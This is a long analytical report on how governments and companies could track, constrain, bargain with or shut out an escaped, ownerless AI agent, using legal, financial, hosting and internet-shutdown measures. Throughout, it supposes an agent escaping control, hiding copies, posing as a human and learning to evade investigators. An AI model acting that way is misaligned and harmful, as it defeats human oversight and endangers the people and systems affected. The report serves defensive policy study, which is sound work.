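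The value of a match therefore depends on which model escaped. A match barely narrows the search if millions of people use the model legitimately. It is strong evidence if the developer never released the model, but then probably only the developer has the examples needed to recognise it. Developers could help investigators recognise unreleased models by sharing their fingerprints, which might have helped Hugging Face to identify its attacker in July.

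### Labelling legitimate agents and checking for humans

Another approach is to label legitimate agents so that unlabelled ones stand out. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent, its user, its developer and the company running it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave a fuller design, in which each ID belongs to one instance of a system, roughly a single chat session, and can list past incidents and the IDs of any agents the instance created. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent running phone scams divides the calls among sub-agents at different AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and police follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

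The 2024 proposal is deliberately limited, concentrating IDs on large payments and on services for contacting people, such as telephone, messaging and crowdwork platforms. Agents without an ID could still use services, perhaps with tighter limits. Chan and colleagues leave open how IDs would work for people who run agents on their own machines, without a company in between. To a payment service, an escaped agent would look much like one of these self-run agents. The service could turn them all away, including harmless ones, or accept them and risk letting in the escaped agent.

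In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues add two tools. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company, as a number plate ties a car to its owner. Agent channels separate agents' traffic from everyone else's, so a payment service could suspend the agents' channel during an incident without blocking people's payments. They also warn that certificates can mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did no checking, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than the sites it didn't.

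An agent can avoid all of this by posing as a human. Proof of personhood is meant to prevent that by showing that an account belongs to a unique person. An issuer, such as a government office or a company that scans irises, checks the person once and gives them a cryptographic credential. When the person opens an account, their device proves that it holds a valid credential and generates a code that works only for that service. The service can then tell whether the same person has registered before without learning who they are.

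The credential cannot show who is using the account afterwards, so an agent could rent an account from a willing person. But if a platform allowed one account per person, the agent would need 100 such people to get 100 accounts, and any of them might go to the police. That would slow the agent down considerably, provided the issuer's checks were sound.

### Finding 100 accounts among 10 million

Even a very good test is unreliable when its target is rare. Suppose a payment company has 10 million accounts and the agent controls 100 of them. A test catches 99% of the agent's accounts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others (its false-positive rate).

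- Agent's accounts flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Innocent accounts flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flagged accounts that are the agent's: 99 ÷ 10,099 ≈ 1%

About 99 in every 100 flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. None of the studies above has shown a false-positive rate as low as the one assumed here. The data from Wang and colleagues do not rule out a rate of 2.7%, at which the company would flag 270,000 innocent accounts.

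A flag can justify reviewing an account, but not freezing it. At half an hour per account, reviewing 10,099 accounts would take 126 people a full working week. A second test with the same error rates would leave 98 of the agent's accounts and only 10 innocent ones, provided the two tests made unrelated mistakes. But their mistakes may be related, because both could flag a customer who uses automation software or fills in forms in an unusual way.

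Watching a known agent is far more practical than screening everybody for an unknown one, because investigators can start with an account they are sure is the agent's and follow its payments and contacts. If that leads to 1,000 accounts, 100 of which are the agent's, the original test flags 99 of the agent's accounts and about one innocent account.

### Who can see what

The table below gives the main legal routes in the United States, where many of the largest cloud and payment companies are based.

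| Layer | What the records show | Who holds them | How US authorities get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud workloads | Customer, payments, chip use, traffic volume | Cloud provider | Subpoena for customer details, warrant for stored content |
| Network traffic | Addresses, times and volumes, but seldom content, because most traffic is encrypted | Internet providers and backbone operators | Court order for addresses and volumes, stricter wiretap order for content |
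| Bank payments | Names, amounts, recipients | Banks and payment companies | Suspicious activity reports, subpoena |
| Cryptocurrency | Transfers between addresses; names only where an exchange has checked them | Anyone, for most ledgers; exchanges, for names | No order for public ledgers; the same routes as for banks at exchanges |
| Online labour | Profile, messages, finished work, payout account | The platform | Subpoena or warrant |

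A cloud provider can monitor its own systems under its terms of service, and it can pass records to the government without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Since the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers have had to hand over data they store abroad when they receive a valid order. The sealed processors described earlier limit what the provider can see, but the provider still knows who is paying.

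Network operators would have a good chance of noticing a terabyte of weights leaving a small office, but little chance of noticing an agent's messages, which are short and look like any other encrypted traffic. American law lets the owner of a hacked computer authorise investigators to intercept an intruder's communications on it, which would help if the host were an unwitting victim. Britain can require operators to keep connection records for up to a year, while the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly restricted blanket retention.

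Banks have to verify customers and report suspicious transactions. US banks normally have 30 days to file a report, which is too slow for an agent that can move money in seconds. Most cryptocurrency ledgers are public, so investigators can follow transfers as they happen, but they usually learn who controls an address only when the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers.

On labour platforms, an account that works around the clock for many clients may attract attention, but a busy agency's account may too. AI-written text is weak evidence that the account holder is an AI, because many human freelancers use AI for their work.

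### Freezing funds, closing accounts and blocking addresses

Banks can freeze an account, and the companies that issue the main dollar-backed crypto tokens can freeze those tokens at a particular address. Nobody can freeze bitcoin at an address, so investigators need the private key to seize it. After the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack of 2021, the FBI had the key to an address where much of the ransom had ended up, and the US Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the roughly 75 bitcoin paid. But two months after about $1.5 billion was stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the exchange's chief executive said that more than two-thirds of the money was still traceable and less than 4% was frozen.

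The law may also be inadequate if nobody owns the agent. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, software that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not block the parts of the software that nobody could change or control, because they were not property. Money in an agent's wallet is easier to seize in principle, since American prosecutors can bring a forfeiture case against the money itself without identifying an owner. To take possession of it, they still need the wallet's key or help from a bank or token issuer.

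Platforms can close accounts quickly under their own terms of service, but the agent can open others. Blocking internet addresses is even faster but less precise. Chan and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that addresses can change and several users can share one, so a block may cut off uninvolved people while the agent moves elsewhere.

These measures can still greatly affect an agent that barely covers its costs. With the $200 weekly income and $168 running costs in Qu and colleagues' examples, an agent would run at a loss if it lost more than 16% of its income. The effect would be much smaller on an agent that steals its computing time or makes large sums from crime.

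Investigators also have to decide when to act. Closing one account warns the agent and cuts off a source of information. For the same reason, police usually prefer to map a criminal network first and then move against all of it together. But if the agent is attacking a hospital, waiting to learn more would be hard to defend.

### Objections to policing an agent

Most of the people under surveillance would be innocent, and governments have misused such powers before. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' telephone records in bulk for years. In 2014 the government's own privacy oversight board said it had not found a single case involving a threat to the country in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Defenders of surveillance would limit it with warrants, independent audits and expiry dates. Expiry dates are awkward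 here because the policing is meant for an agent that will be around indefinitely. Barnett and colleagues use the same concern to argue for earlier controls on AI development. They expect that regulating dangerous AI after its release would be much more invasive, if it is possible at all.

Identity checks could also hurt people who need anonymity. Chan and colleagues warn that whistleblowing, personal safety and the expression of new ideas could suffer. Checks based on official documents would exclude the roughly 800 million people who, by the World Bank's estimate, have none. Proof of personhood partly answers this objection if it reveals only that the holder is a person, and if services require it only for risky activities. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues also warn that someone could commit crimes using another user's agent ID, leaving the innocent user falsely accused and unable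 to prove the system wrong. They therefore recommend that IDs should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

Human accomplices can defeat many of these checks. North Korean IT workers have obtained remote jobs at American companies with stolen identities and helpers inside the United States. One helper, an Arizona woman who kept the companies' laptops running in her home, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in 2025. Her scheme involved 309 companies and brought in more than $17 million. Police can arrest and question people, unlike copies of an agent, but this scheme ran for about three years before she was caught. An agent could also hire people for ordinary errands without telling them whom they were working for.

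The comparison with organised crime is weakest if the agent becomes more capable while the authorities watch it. It could save money, acquire more machines and learn from each account closure what gives it away. If it breaks into the investigators' own systems, it could read their plans, so they would need communications that it cannot access. But defenders improve too, as developers keep releasing stronger models. An escaped agent keeps its original weights unless it can train or steal new ones, and training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one. The policing approach looks reasonable for an agent that falls further behind new models each year, but it would be a serious mistake with one that can improve itself on the hardware it already has.

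### Deterring the agent or bargaining with it

If an agent has goals of its own, responders could try to influence its choices through deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known deterrence proposal in AI policy, is about states threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, as Barnett and colleagues summarise it. To deter an agent, responders would have to threaten the agent itself, for instance by warning that they will freeze its funds and hunt down its copies if it attacks anyone. They would also have to hold back while it behaves, because the agent gains nothing by restraint if they intend to delete every copy they find anyway.

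The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the fullest case for bargaining in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which discusses advanced AI systems in general rather than fugitives in particular. They argue that without legal rights for AI, humans and an AI with different goals face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by striking first, whatever it expects the other to do, although both would prefer peace. A single promise of peace would not be credible, but rights to own property, make contracts and sue would allow many small trades, which over time would give both sides something to lose from a fight.

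A government could offer an escaped agent supervised computing time, payment for useful work, or a promise to archive its weights instead of deleting them. In return, the agent could disclose the locations of its copies, the keys to its wallets or details of security flaws it had found. But an agent has no legal standing to enforce a promise, and a later government could break it. Rewards might also encourage people to release more agents. Each side would need to trust the other less if an independent body held payments in escrow and released them in stages as the agent delivered.

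Checking that the agent has kept its side is harder. Suppose the deal forbids hidden copies. If the agent weighs costs against benefits, the threat works only when

q × L > G

where q is the chance that investigators find a hidden copy, L is what the agent would then lose, and G is what it gains by keeping one. If q is 5%, the loss has to be more than 20 times the gain. The gain could be very large, because a hidden copy is also the agent's insurance against being cheated. Moreover, the copy at the negotiating table may not be able to commit the others, which have had different experiences and may have different plans.

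If the agent lists the locations of its copies, investigators can go to each address and confirm that a copy is there. They still cannot confirm that the list is complete, because an unlisted copy of the weights could be on a disconnected disk, using no power and sending no traffic.

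## Sanctions and other pressure on the places that host it

Even a disconnected disk has an owner and sits in a building under some state's legal authority. Advocates of putting pressure on hosts therefore argue that an agent survives only where someone lets it, and that responders should concentrate on making those people or organizations act. Governments already go after companies that rent servers to cybercriminals when they cannot reach the criminals themselves.

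### Four kinds of host

Pressure works only on a host that could act differently. An unaware host does not know that its machines hold a copy of the agent. An unable host knows but lacks the skill, money or legal power to remove it. An indifferent host could remove the copy but does not think it worth the trouble, perhaps because the agent pays its bills on time. A complicit host wants the agent there for the rent, the work it does or the damage it causes to an enemy.

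Governments fall into the same four groups, and a government may be in a different group from the companies on its territory. For example, an indifferent data-centre owner may operate in a country whose police have nobody who can examine a server.

| Host | What is missing | What is likely to work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Information | An exact address, with evidence | Fear of punishment leads other hosts to hide what they find |
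| Unable | Skills, money or legal powers | Visiting engineers, spare hardware, legal help | Threats change nothing |
| Indifferent | A reason to act | Fines, loss of network connections, sanctions | The host closes one account and stops there |
| Complicit | Willingness | Seizure by its own state, sanctions on it and its suppliers, force as a last resort | The host warns the agent or moves it |

A complicit host will usually claim to be unaware of the agent, so responders may not know whether a host is complicit. Notifying the host is an easy way to find out. An honest host that receives a specific address and an offer of help will normally act within hours. One that does nothing by the deadline is either unable or unwilling to act, and its answer to the offer of help may show which.

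### Notice, seizure and disconnection

A useful notice gives the machine's internet address, the time and nature of the suspicious activity, instructions for isolating the machine without destroying evidence, and a person to call. Responders should deliver it by telephone or in person if the agent might be able to read the host's email.

If a hosting company ignores the notice, the police where it keeps its servers can seize them. This is the most thorough measure short of the host's cooperation, because investigators get the machines. In May 2026 European police, with support from the FBI, took down 1VPNS, a service that ransomware gangs used to hide their internet addresses. US sanctions did not follow until July, according to Global Sanctions' *US adds 3 to cyber sanctions list* (2026).

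Foreign authorities cannot seize servers in a state that refuses to help, but they can try to cut the servers' connections. A hosting company reaches the rest of the internet through larger networks called transit providers. If every transit provider drops the company, nobody outside can reach its servers. In November 2008, two American providers dropped McColo, a hosting company in California that served spammers, and the world's spam fell by half or more, by most estimates. A few days later, McColo briefly regained a connection through another provider, and the operator of one network of hijacked computers used it to move to new servers. Spam recovered within months. An agent cut off in this way would keep running offline and could use a similar gap to move to new servers.

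No central office can order a disconnection. ICANN coordinates the internet's domain names, and the RIPE NCC allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Both refused when Ukraine asked them to cut off Russian networks in 2022, according to EuRepoC's *Are Internet Sanctions a Good Idea?*. A later proposal would create a body of government and non-government members that could impose internet sanctions through shared blocklists. Without such a body, responders have to persuade or compel the transit providers one at a time.

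### Financial sanctions and export controls

Sanctions reach companies that the police cannot. The US Treasury's notice *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* describes one example, the sanctions on Aeza Group, a hosting company in St Petersburg. The Treasury froze everything Aeza owned in the United States or that Americans held for it, and banned Americans from almost all dealings with it. The Treasury can fine a company for breaking the ban even if the company did so unknowingly. The freeze also extends automatically to any business in which listed parties together own at least half. Three of the four Aeza managers on the list each held 33% of the company, so if any two of them held the same shares in a new company, the freeze would cover it too.

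A host with no American assets or customers may not care about being listed. Secondary sanctions are meant for that case and penalise foreigners who deal with the listed party, for example by closing a foreign bank's dollar accounts, even if the dealings have no other connection to the United States. The host might then lose its bank, its transit provider or its hardware dealer. The Aeza notice includes a warning of this kind of penalty to financial institutions and others. Other governments often resent this use of American power, and since 1996 EU law has forbidden European companies to obey certain US secondary sanctions.

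Governments can also block chip sales to a host or its country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states control AI chips as they control enriched uranium, and ban further shipments to buyers who divert them. Such a ban would hurt a state that wants to build a large AI industry. But it would not affect the chips a copy of the agent is already running on, so it is mainly useful as a threat made in advance.

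Sanctions can also disrupt services they weren't aimed at. When the Treasury listed 1VPNS in July 2026, it included the web address of the service's channel on Telegram, the messaging app. The registry for the .me domain responded by suspending t.me, which all of Telegram's short links use, worldwide. Service resumed about a day later, after Telegram had removed the channels, according to TechRadar's *US sanctions on rogue VPN accidentally break Telegram's short links worldwide*. Meduza's *U.S. Treasury sanctions on a VPN service knocked out Telegram’s short-link domain* (2026) relays a claim that the Treasury asked for the block. The registry's statement refers only to the listing, so the registry may have been too cautious. An agent that used many ordinary services would create many more chances for this sort of mistake.

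### What sanctioned hosting companies did next

The closest precedent is the campaign against "bulletproof" hosting companies, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints from victims and police. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers in February 2025 and Media Land in November. The US Treasury alone sanctioned Aeza in July 2025, though it coordinated with Britain's National Crime Agency when it listed Aeza's front company in Britain.

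The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that had provided servers to the ransomware gang LockBit, according to The Moscow Times' *US, UK and Australia Sanction Russian Cyber Firm Zservers Over Ransomware Attacks* (2025). Britain also sanctioned its British front company, XHost, and six employees, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Within days, Dutch police took 127 of Zservers' servers in Amsterdam offline. The police could do this because the Russian company had kept the machines in a country whose police were willing to act.

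Aeza kept operating under other names after the sanctions of 1 July. By 20 July, the security company Silent Push had detected Aeza's internet addresses moving to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. Four months later, the American and British governments sanctioned Hypercore, front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, and Aeza's new director, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*.

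A fourth company, Stark Industries, prepared for EU sanctions before they were imposed in May 2025. Its owners learned of the plan from the press about 12 days beforehand and moved many of its addresses to a new company in Moldova, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025). GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game* traces a further move to a Dutch company between August and November. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* concludes that sanctions by one region are not enough when a host controls its own addresses and can reassign them.

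The most detailed evidence concerns Media Land, a bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and its allies. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* quotes a senior British police officer predicting that sanctions would make it harder for criminals to carry out their schemes. Two months later, in the last full week of January 2026, Media Land's network still had about 2,048 internet addresses, and it was hosting sites that imitated delivery companies and scanning other people's machines for weaknesses, according to Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant*.

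The service faltered in late April, when its owner, Alexander Volosovik, disappeared from the criminal forums. A Moscow court had put him under house arrest in a case about payment fraud. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) tracked 2,240 of his customers' domains from April to June. By June, 801 were no longer active, 283 had moved elsewhere, and 1,156, just over half, still ran on his known infrastructure. Some of the 801 would have disappeared anyway, because criminals often abandon domains within weeks. The service may have continued without him because somebody else was running it, or because the machines kept running as he had set them up.

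The EU listed Volosovik, Media Land and its sister company ML.Cloud on 13 July 2026, nearly eight months after the first three governments did. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) gives ML.Cloud's place of registration as Riga, the capital of an EU member state. The listing was part of the first cyber sanctions that Britain and the EU had announced together, according to Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026). On 14 July, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Volosovik and two associates, and the State Department offered $10 million for information about them.

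The Treasury says the ultimate goal of sanctions is to change behaviour, but none of these companies is known to have changed its own. The campaign did have some success with a more modest goal of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which is to push criminals towards ordinary providers that answer complaints. In Intel 471's sample, 84 domains moved to one such provider, Cloudflare. Intel 471, which sells intelligence on this market, expects lasting results only if authorities also disrupt the networks, domain sellers and payment services behind each host.

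An agent's hosts might find it harder than bulletproof hosts do to start again under a new name. A bulletproof host deals in internet addresses and cheap servers, which it can replace in days. Volosovik rented many of his from 19 other hosting companies. A copy of a large model needs a server with eight scarce accelerators, and a sanctioned host would struggle to buy another. The bulletproof hosting precedent is therefore a better guide to small models, and to the relays and websites an agent might use, than to copies of a frontier model.

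No government had publicly adopted sanctions for hosting a rogue AI agent by early December 2026. Existing rules would probably cover some hosts. The US order used in the Aeza case applies to anyone complicit in serious hacking from abroad, and the EU's July package included those "enabling or facilitating" attacks, according to EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem*. A company that knowingly rented servers to an agent that was stealing could fall under both. A company hosting an escaped agent that had not yet harmed anyone probably would not, so to act earlier, a government would have to make the hosting itself grounds for sanctions.

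### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a host gains G by keeping a copy and would have to spend C to remove it. If it refuses, it has a probability p of getting caught and paying a penalty F. Complying costs it C. Refusing brings in G but costs p × F on average. The host complies if

p × F > G + C

With a gain of $50 million, a cost of $20 million and a 30% chance of detection, 30% of the penalty must exceed $70 million, so the penalty must exceed about $233 million.

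Authorities can also lower the penalty needed to make a host comply. Doubling the chance of detection to 60% would reduce it to about $117 million. Paying the host's $20 million removal costs instead would reduce it to about $167 million. A penalty cannot take more than the host has, so a company worth $100 million would comply only if the chance of detection were above 70%. Rebranding weakens the threat further, because a host that expects to escape half of any penalty through a front company would comply only if the official penalty were above $467 million.

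The calculation so far assumes that the host can find the copy. Let s be the chance that a search succeeds. The host pays C for the search in any case. With probability s it finds the copy, which means giving up G but avoiding the expected penalty, p × F. Searching is worthwhile only if s × (p × F − G) > C, which is the same as

p × F > G + C/s

| Chance that a search succeeds | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
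| 100% | $233 million |
| 50% | $300 million |
| 10% | $833 million |
| 1% | $6.8 billion |
| 0% | No penalty is enough |

C/s grows without limit as s approaches zero. A host that cannot find the copy will face the penalty whether or not it searches, so a larger penalty gives it no reason to search. This also holds for an unaware host that gains nothing from the copy, because C/s still grows when G is zero.

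It would therefore make more sense to penalise hosts for refusing to search, ignoring a notice or concealing a discovery, because every host can avoid those penalties however well the agent hides. Hosts that promptly report a copy would also need protection from punishment. Otherwise, a company that found one might be safest deleting the logs and telling nobody.

### What international law requires of the host state

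If a company will not act, other states can turn to its government. The International Court of Justice set out the basic duty in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, when it said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and 44 sailors died. The Court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because they could not have been laid without its knowledge and it had given no warning.

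That reasoning suits an agent nobody owns, since the victim does not have to prove who created it. Proving what the host state knew is harder, because the Court held that control of a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there, though it accepted circumstantial evidence. A detailed notice from the victim state would settle much of the argument over what the host knew.

States disagree about how far this duty, which lawyers call due diligence, applies online. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat it as binding law. Britain and Israel have said there is too little state practice to establish such a rule. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN, including experts from the US, Russia and China, agreed only on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow such use of their territory. Most supporters of a binding duty do not think it requires a state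 to monitor all its networks. They think a state must take the steps it reasonably can once it knows about the harm, so a poor country that tries and fails has not breached the duty.

If the host state has broken its duty, the victim state may take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that become lawful as a response to another state's wrong. It might break into the server and disable the copy. It normally has to demand compliance first, but not in an emergency. The countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end when the host state complies. Measures that are unfriendly but legal, such as withholding aid, don't require a prior wrong. Most sanctions on private hosting companies fall into this category.

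### When nobody directs the agent

A victim state normally tries to show that another state was behind an attack. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of people who follow its instructions or act under its direction or control. If nobody directs the agent, its attacks cannot be attributed to any state, and the victim can complain only about the host state's failure to stop it. The host state could become responsible for the attacks themselves if it openly adopted them as its own. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible on those grounds in 1980, after Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran.

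A state that doesn't know it is hosting the agent, or can't stop it, may have done nothing wrong, in which case the victim state can't lawfully take countermeasures against it. The victim could still plead necessity, which doesn't require the host state to be at fault. Necessity excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, provided the act doesn't seriously harm the host state's essential interests. Disabling one server might qualify, but not if it meant cutting off the country's hospitals.

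The UN Security Council has more freedom because it does not need to find anyone at fault. Once it identifies a threat to peace, Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order all members to impose measures short of force. These can include interrupting economic relations and "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which could cover internet connections. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though no state or person had caused it deliberately. A similar finding about an ownerless agent would depart little from that precedent.

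UN Security Council sanctions on states that sheltered individuals worked slowly or not at all. Libya surrendered two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing for trial in 1999, seven years after sanctions began. The Taliban came under sanctions in 1999 for sheltering Osama bin Laden and were still sheltering him on 11 September 2001. Any of the Council's five permanent members can also veto a resolution, including one aimed at itself.

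Some governments claim a right to use force without the Council's approval. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state that suffers an armed attack by a non-state group may strike the group in another country if that country's government will not or cannot stop it. The United States relied on this argument when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Mexico, Brazil and other states have objected to the doctrine, and the International Court of Justice has never endorsed it. The doctrine would rarely permit a strike against an agent, because theft and most hacking fall well short of an armed attack, and bombing one data centre would be hard to justify as necessary if copies elsewhere could continue the attack.

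### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose sabotage for a different problem, a race between great powers to build a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work). They expect rivals to feel threatened whether or not the leading state keeps control of its AI, and so to disable the project before it is finished. Large data centres are hard to hide or defend, so each state has to assume that a reckless project would be attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

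The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model turns out badly. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, then physical attacks on data centres, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary". To keep a standoff from becoming a war, they want states to make these steps known in advance, build large data centres far from cities and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services.

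If the plan works at all, it works because a government with a great deal to lose decides whether to continue the project. An escaped agent has no such government to deter. Destroying one copy does little harm to the others, which may already be in several countries. A training project also stays in one place for months, which gives saboteurs time to prepare, whereas a fast connection can carry a large model's weights to another data centre in minutes.

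Hendrycks and colleagues restrict deterrence to rational states. They would deal with terrorists and other unpredictable actors by keeping chips and model weights away from them. An ownerless agent belongs with the unpredictable actors. Hendrycks and colleagues are pessimistic about recovering from an escape, writing that if one powerful system gets loose, "there may be no wrestling back control". They suggest ways to prevent an escape but give no plan for tracking down the agent afterwards.

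Sabotage could remove copies from a data centre whose owner refuses to act, if responders knew where every copy was. The threat of sabotage could also deter the host state, since a government tempted to shelter a useful agent might reconsider if it expected to lose the whole data centre. The threat is less believable when the data centre also serves banks and hospitals, and sabotage could start a war if the host state has nuclear weapons.

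The threat could also backfire. A government whose laboratory had lost control of an agent might keep quiet for fear that its rivals would attack, and everyone would lose the hours when containment was easiest. States could reduce that danger by promising help to any government that reports an escape at once and lets others verify its response. The offer would also help them judge a government that had released an agent on purpose and claimed that nobody controlled it. They might never prove who was behind the agent, but they could see whether that government let outsiders examine the machines.

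## Internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulse and counter-AI

Dealing with hosts one at a time takes days at best and often months. An agent with copies in dozens of countries might cause catastrophic harm sooner than that. Some researchers have therefore looked for measures that would affect every copy at once, including those nobody had found. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at the American think tank RAND, examined three: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear explosions in space to destroy electronics, and releasing other AI systems to fight the agent.

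His paper assumes that the agent has spread around the world or soon will, and that the authorities have judged it a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger to people and to the survival of the US government. He considers only options that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. That excludes cutting power to particular data centres and trying to deter or persuade the agent, although he thinks such measures are probably essential to an overall plan. He also dropped missile strikes and high-powered microwave weapons after a brief look, because they would be hard to use on a global scale.

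Experts disagree about whether an agent could spread that far. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra says that the internet's mix of manufacturers and operating systems protects it, because there is no single system to compromise. John Thickstun of Cornell University adds that agents would need human help to get enough computing power. These are good reasons to doubt a takeover of the whole internet, but governments could be considering Vermeer's options well before that, because a few hundred copies in twenty countries would already be beyond any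 one government's reach.

### Three ways to shut down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the agent from copying itself elsewhere and its existing copies from working together, but it would not remove those copies. Vermeer considers three methods, each targeting a different part of the internet.

The first method targets routing. The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the information on. If a network withdraws these announcements, the rest of the world can no longer find a route to it, even though its cables and machines still work. Facebook accidentally withdrew its own announcements in October 2021. Its services were unreachable for about six hours, and its engineers lost many of the internal tools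 they normally used to fix such problems.

To do the same to the whole internet, the largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, would have to withdraw their routes at almost the same moment. Vermeer sets out three conditions for this to work:

- The US government would have to gain control of nearly all these carriers at once, although most of them are probably based abroad and nobody publishes a definitive list.
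- The agent would have to be unable to set up fast routes of its own through smaller or private networks.
- The carriers would have to be able to stop routing quickly once they were under US control.

He doubts the second condition most, because a capable agent might easily build new routes through systems it already controlled. Automatic monitoring might also reverse or filter such a large change. Losing a single carrier has little effect on the internet as a whole. In August 2020, a fault disabled much of CenturyLink, one of the largest carriers, for several hours, and the internet company Cloudflare measured a drop of only 3.5% in worldwide traffic.

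A more secure version of the routing rules relies on digital certificates, which ultimately depend on five regional registries. Someone who controlled the certificates could make networks reject each other's routes. However, few networks use this version. In a 2022 survey of operators with a particular interest in routing security, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early release.

The second method targets the domain name system, which translates website names and other domain names into numerical addresses. A computer that has no stored answer for a name starts its search at a root server, which directs it to the servers responsible for .com, .org and so on. There are 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers this method more practical than taking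 control of the carriers. But the 13 servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and the operators would have to shut down all of them.

Even then, the effect would be gradual because other servers keep copies of recent answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. The more serious weakness is that an agent does not need domain names, because it can store the numerical addresses of the machines it uses. It could therefore keep communicating while most people could not open a website.

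The third method is to disconnect the equipment. Networks exchange traffic in more than 1,000 buildings called internet exchange points. Submarine cables, of which over 600 are active or planned, reportedly carry more than 99% of traffic between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, which Vermeer considers impossible in any useful time. Large companies also connect their networks directly to each other, some through their own undersea cables, and satellites provide further routes.

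A simple calculation shows why redundancy is so hard to overcome. Suppose 50 independent links connect two regions, and responders have a 95% chance of cutting each one. The chance that they cut all 50 is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

There is therefore a 92% chance that at least one link survives.

### Whether a partial shutdown would be enough

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, argues that responders can disrupt an agent without shutting down the internet completely, though he expects it would probably keep spreading. How much a partial shutdown helps depends on what the agent needs to send. Over a surviving satellite link at 10 megabits per second, the example model would take more than nine days to transfer, while a 1,000-word message of about 6 kilobytes would take about 5 milliseconds, plus the signal's travel time. Cutting the fastest links would therefore slow the spread of large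 models between continents much more than it would hinder existing copies from planning an attack together. The agent could still copy itself within a region in minutes if fast local connections survived.

The United States might also struggle to carry out its own part of a shutdown. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks six possible domestic responses from least to most drastic. Forcing companies to disconnect a site from the network comes fifth, just before cutting its electricity. Officials would have to reach many private companies, a single missed connection could defeat the effort, and the relevant legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both. The Communications Act of 1934, for example, lets the president close communications facilities during a war or under threat of war, but no president has used it to shut down the internet.

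Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately dangerous agent at a known site. They accept that officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in a civilisational emergency. That would remove one source of delay, but somebody would still have to contact all the companies and check that they had acted. Responders would then need to find and remove the remaining copies without using the internet.

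### What got through national shutdowns

Governments have often cut off their own countries, usually during protests, so there is some evidence of what a shutdown does.

| Shutdown | Length | What it stopped | What still got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January–February 2011 | 5 days | Nearly all connections between Egyptian networks and the outside world | One provider that served the stock exchange, for the first few days; dial-up calls to foreign providers; satellite phones |
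| Iran, November 2019 | About a week | Most access to foreign sites, with connectivity falling to about 5% of normal | Banks and other domestic services on Iran's national network; a few foreign connections |
| Afghanistan, September–October 2025 | About 2 days | Nearly all internet access and much of the mobile phone service | Radio and a small number of satellite links |

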